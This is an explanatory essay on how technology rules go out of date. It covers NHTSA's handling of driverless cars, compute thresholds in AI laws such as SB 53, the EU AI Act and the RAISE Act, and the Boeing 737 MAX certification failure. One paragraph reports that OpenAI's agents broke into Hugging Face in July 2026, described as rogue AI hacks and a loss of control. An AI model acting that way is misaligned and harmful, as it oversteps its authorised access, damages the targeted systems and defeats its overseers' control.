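General Motors applied in January 2018 for an exemption from federal safety standards for a car without manual controls. It argued that the standards contained three kinds of human-centred requirement (controls for the driver, information for the driver, and protection for the people inside) and that only protection still mattered in its car. NHTSA never ruled on the application. GM withdrew it in 2020, applied again in 2022 for a purpose-built robotaxi called the Origin, and shelved the Origin in July 2024.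 GM blamed regulatory uncertainty over the unusual design but also said its alternative would cost much less per vehicle, so the standards were probably only part of the reason. An exemption would have covered at most 2,500 vehicles a year, too few to pay for a normal car factory.

Companies could still run driverless services under the standards if their cars kept some useless equipment. Waymo built its business this way, using ordinary cars with steering wheels and pedals. But a company that wanted to redesign the cabin had to wait or, like Tesla, certify its car and risk an investigation.

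The delay also worked against people worried about safety. In comments on the 2018 request, some safety advocates asked NHTSA to write new standards for driving systems before it removed any old ones. Eight years later, the agency had proposed removing several old standards and had no standard for how the software drives. In 2026 a manufacturer had to worry about a foot control its car didn't need, while no standard covered driving into closed freeway lanes, which Waymo's cars kept doing. NHTSA could still act through recalls, but only after the problem had appeared in the cars.

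### Counting operations

To identify general-purpose AI models that might be dangerous, lawmakers chose to measure training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26.

The higher figure, 10^26 operations, comes from an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. The threshold was therefore above the models known at the time, and it was reasonable to expect the next generation to cross it.

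Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. According to a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, someone later clarified that the figure includes the training that follows the initial stage (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). California law also counts that later training when measuring a model's training compute.

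SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic. The law applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold, and a reply to the LessWrong post pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well exceed it. But the law requires the public transparency report only for models that are themselves above the threshold, so a Claude model could be among the best in the world and not legally need one. Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its models anyway, so for now the gap matters more for a less forthcoming developer that keeps all its models just under the threshold.

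An official who relied on public estimates would have had the wrong list of covered models, and California doesn't require developers to publish the real figures.

The total also depends on which operations count. A developer can train a very large "teacher" model, keep it in-house and use it to train a smaller one, as Waymo does with its driving software. California's definition doesn't mention the teacher's operations. If they don't count, the released model may stay under the threshold even though the operations used to train both models far exceed it.

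### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, through better training methods, data and network designs. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated in December 2025 that these gains reduce the computation needed by about a factor of six each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^26 ÷ 6^*t* after *t* years. It will need a tenth as many operations after log 10 ÷ log 6, or about 1.29 years, which is a little over 15 months.

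| Time since the capability needed 10^26 operations | Operations needed | Thresholds that would catch a model just above this figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^26 | California, New York and EU |
| 12 months | 1.7 × 10^25 | EU |
| 15 months | 10^25 | EU, barely |
| 24 months | 2.8 × 10^24 | None |
| 36 months | 4.6 × 10^23 | None |

The result is fairly sensitive to the estimated rate of efficiency gains. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the tenfold drop would take about 25 months, and at tenfold a year it would take 12. Progress is also uneven, and a company that doesn't know the leaders' methods can't benefit from them yet. But at any of these rates, a threshold goes out of date faster than most legislatures amend a law.

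Developers usually use efficiency gains to train a better model rather than to make last year's model more cheaply. The strongest models may therefore stay above a fixed threshold for years, and a law meant only to cover the frontier might keep working tolerably well. A law meant to cover a particular danger, such as help with building a biological weapon, would not, because the number of operations needed to train a model that poses that danger keeps falling.

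Other critics complain that thresholds catch too many companies. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. The draft treated models above 10^25 operations as frontier systems. Sacks asked whether that was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

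Computation gets cheaper, so an amount that only a few companies could afford in 2023 will be within reach of many more by 2028. Over time, a fixed computation threshold covers more companies that are nowhere near the frontier and misses more models with abilities that once worried lawmakers. Raising the threshold would help those companies but miss more of the dangerous models. Lowering it sixfold every year would keep up with a given danger, but within three years it would also cover models that a modest company can train.

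Efficiency gains also threaten plans for international agreements. The LessWrong post by backslashN points out that many proposals depend on governments monitoring the large computer clusters where companies train advanced models. If a smaller, unmonitored cluster can train such models too, inspectors at the large ones won't find it.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute thresholds as an initial filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look. This is the best defence of the thresholds, which were never meant to measure danger precisely. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, but testers can't measure what a model can do until the model exists. Thousands of small companies can also use a threshold to establish, at almost no cost, that the law doesn't apply to them.

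This defence implies that the threshold should be low and the first duty light, which some of its supporters may not like. Catching a harmless model does little harm if the next step is a short form, but if the filter misses a dangerous model, nobody may examine it. SB 53 partly follows this pattern by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with high revenue, but its first threshold is high.

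The EU has more room to correct mistakes than California. The Commission can classify a model below the training compute threshold of 10^25 operations as a systemic risk, based on factors such as its test results and number of users, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model should not be classified this way. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation. California's technology department must recommend updates every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. In each case, officials have to know that a model below the threshold exists and what it can do.

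Several alternatives avoid counting operations:

- Capability tests measure what lawmakers care about, but they come late, and a test may not bring out everything a model can do.
- Spending or revenue identifies companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that laws should cover developers that spend a great deal on AI research. This would also reach models that a company never sells. It would miss a small team that gets a dangerous result cheaply.
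- Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The lower the loss, the better the model has learned.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's loss figures in November 2026. He suggested that laboratories commit to not going below certain loss levels until they get better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's figures. Loss solves the efficiency problem, because a more efficient method that produces an equally good model gives the same loss. But it doesn't reflect what models learn in reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches skills such as solving science problems and writing code, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do. Regulators would also have to make every developer measure loss on the same text, or the figures wouldn't be comparable.

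None of these is clearly better on its own. A law that covered any model meeting at least one of several tests would be harder to evade but would take more work to comply with.

An AI law's definition of a reportable incident can become outdated, just as its threshold for the number of operations can. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said the governor should have signed an earlier bill instead of vetoing it in 2024. That bill's definition included a model acting on its own without a user's request, but only if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm,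 so the attack might not have met that definition either.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe an "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers. If they act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, they leave society exposed. SB 53 was supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence about AI risks, but that is harder when its definition of an incident leaves out the Hugging Face attack.

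### The Boeing 737 MAX

The rules for cars and AI models themselves reflected an outdated picture. In the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, officials at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judged a piece of the plane's flight software by an earlier version of its design. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, 189 on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and 157 on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019.

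The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward on the wing. In some manoeuvres, they made the nose rise more readily than the handling rules allowed. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

As Boeing first described it, MCAS would act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It would activate only when both the g-force and the angle between the wing and the oncoming air were high, and it could tilt the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing found that the aircraft also needed help with handling at low speed. The tail has less effect at low speed, so engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times as much. They also removed the g-force condition, because a slow aircraft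 near a stall may not produce a high g-force. After that, a wrong reading from one angle sensor was enough to activate MCAS, which could also act again after the pilots had corrected it.

Both crashes began with a wrong reading from this sensor. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

The transportation department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training said they did not. Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents that detailed the change. A review by experts from NASA, the FAA and nine foreign aviation authorities had found in 2019 that the agency received information about MCAS in fragments and that nobody had presented the system as a whole. The reviewers thought the technical staff would probably have asked for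 a special examination of this new use of the stabiliser if they had known the details.

The training officials agreed that pilots who already flew the 737 didn't need simulator sessions for the MAX, and that the manuals didn't need to mention MCAS. Boeing had a strong interest in both decisions because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed the simulator. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud the following year.

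A regulator can evidently have the right information and still act on a mistaken understanding if that information doesn't reach the people making the decision. The same could happen at NHTSA if its defects office learned something about Waymo's architecture from a confidential answer and the officials writing performance tests never heard about it.

Behavioural tests did not catch the problem either. The NTSB found that Boeing had simulated an unwanted MCAS activation but not the sensor fault that could cause one. In the real aircraft, that fault also set off several other warnings, which made it much harder for the pilots to work out what was happening. Someone who knew that one sensor could trigger MCAS would have had an obvious reason to ask for a simulation of that sensor failing.

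Better information also didn't lead to a quick decision. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew how MCAS worked and estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared new software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

### Regulating behaviour instead of design

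If descriptions of a design go out of date so easily, regulators could stop relying on them and instead say what a car must do, test whether it does, and leave the engineering to the company. A rule that a car must stop for a school bus works equally well for Waymo's several networks and for a single network that turns images into steering commands. It doesn't need rewriting when a company changes its architecture, and it doesn't favour one company's approach.

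NHTSA has chosen roughly this path. On the day it proposed to change the brake rule, it withdrew its plan for a voluntary programme in which companies would have submitted information about their designs. The agency had hoped to oversee a large share of driverless operations through the programme, but the industry's comments suggested that hardly any companies would join. Crowell & Moring quote a carmakers' association that expected the reporting burden to outweigh the benefits for most applicants. The National Safety Council, by contrast, wanted the programme to be mandatory.

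Separately, NHTSA is working on performance requirements for automated driving. An entry in the Office of Management and Budget's list of planned rules describes "behavioral competencies", things a driving system must be able to do, with objective and repeatable tests for each. NHTSA also wants to find measurements that predict and track safety for each competency. It scheduled its first request for comments for October 2026, and Morrison told Bloomberg that he aimed to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

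These tests would fill a gap. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* notes that the brake proposal only ensures that a car can "physically stop when commanded". The measured stopping distance starts when the software sends the command, so it excludes the distance the car travels while the software detects a child and determines that it should brake. At 100 km/h, a car covers almost 14 metres in half a second. The brake standard has never counted a human driver's reaction time either, but licensing authorities test human drivers separately.

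The law requires safety standards to be objective, which NHTSA interprets to mean that a test must give identical results under identical conditions. Morrison wants a manufacturer to be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. This is fair to companies, but it also lets them know what the test is, and they can benefit from that without cheating. If a company's engineers add thousands of simulated versions of the official school bus scene to the training data, the car may become excellent at handling that scene but no better at handling a bus parked at an odd angle on a hill.

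NHTSA could reduce this problem by publishing ranges instead of single values. Its 2024 standard on automatic emergency braking already does this for vehicle speed. A school bus test could allow any distance, angle and light level within stated limits, and the manufacturer would have to certify the car for all of them. But checking a claim takes more tests when the conditions vary more.

### Rare failures and changed software

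A failure too rare to show up in a short test can still happen every week across a large fleet. Suppose a car wrongly passes one stopped school bus in every 1,000. It would complete a 20-run test without an error 98% of the time, and a 100-run test about 90% of the time. If the company's fleet meets 5,000 stopped buses a week, its cars will illegally pass about five of them.

Some failures also happen only after a combination of events that a test track won't reproduce. In the Austin incident of January 2026, a Waymo correctly stopped for the bus and drove on only after a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. A tester who watched the car stop might have recorded a pass. NHTSA says its tests should cover the "concept of operations", which could include remote assistance, but to design such a test the agency has to know how the system is designed, including when the car requests help and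 what the assistant sees.

Software updates also raise a legal problem, because a manufacturer certifies a vehicle before selling it and may then replace the software many times. Federal law forbids a manufacturer from "knowingly" disabling a part or design feature that it installed to meet a standard. If a performance standard for driving around school buses had existed in August 2025, Waymo's new software might have caused its cars to violate it. But Waymo did not connect the update with school buses until October, so it would have been hard to show that the company acted knowingly.

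A stricter rule could require companies to repeat every test after every significant update. This would take too long on a track because developers may release new software every few weeks, but a simulator can run thousands of scenes overnight. NHTSA would then depend on the accuracy of the company's simulator, which is also proprietary AI. The agency could check the simulator by picking some scenes, running them on a track with a real car, and comparing the results.

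The company would also have to decide which updates are significant, or repeat the tests for every update. Testing every update is probably safer, because the engineers who changed Waymo's traffic predictions had little reason to pick out the school bus test, and a regulator who knew only how the cars had behaved in July would have had no reason to.
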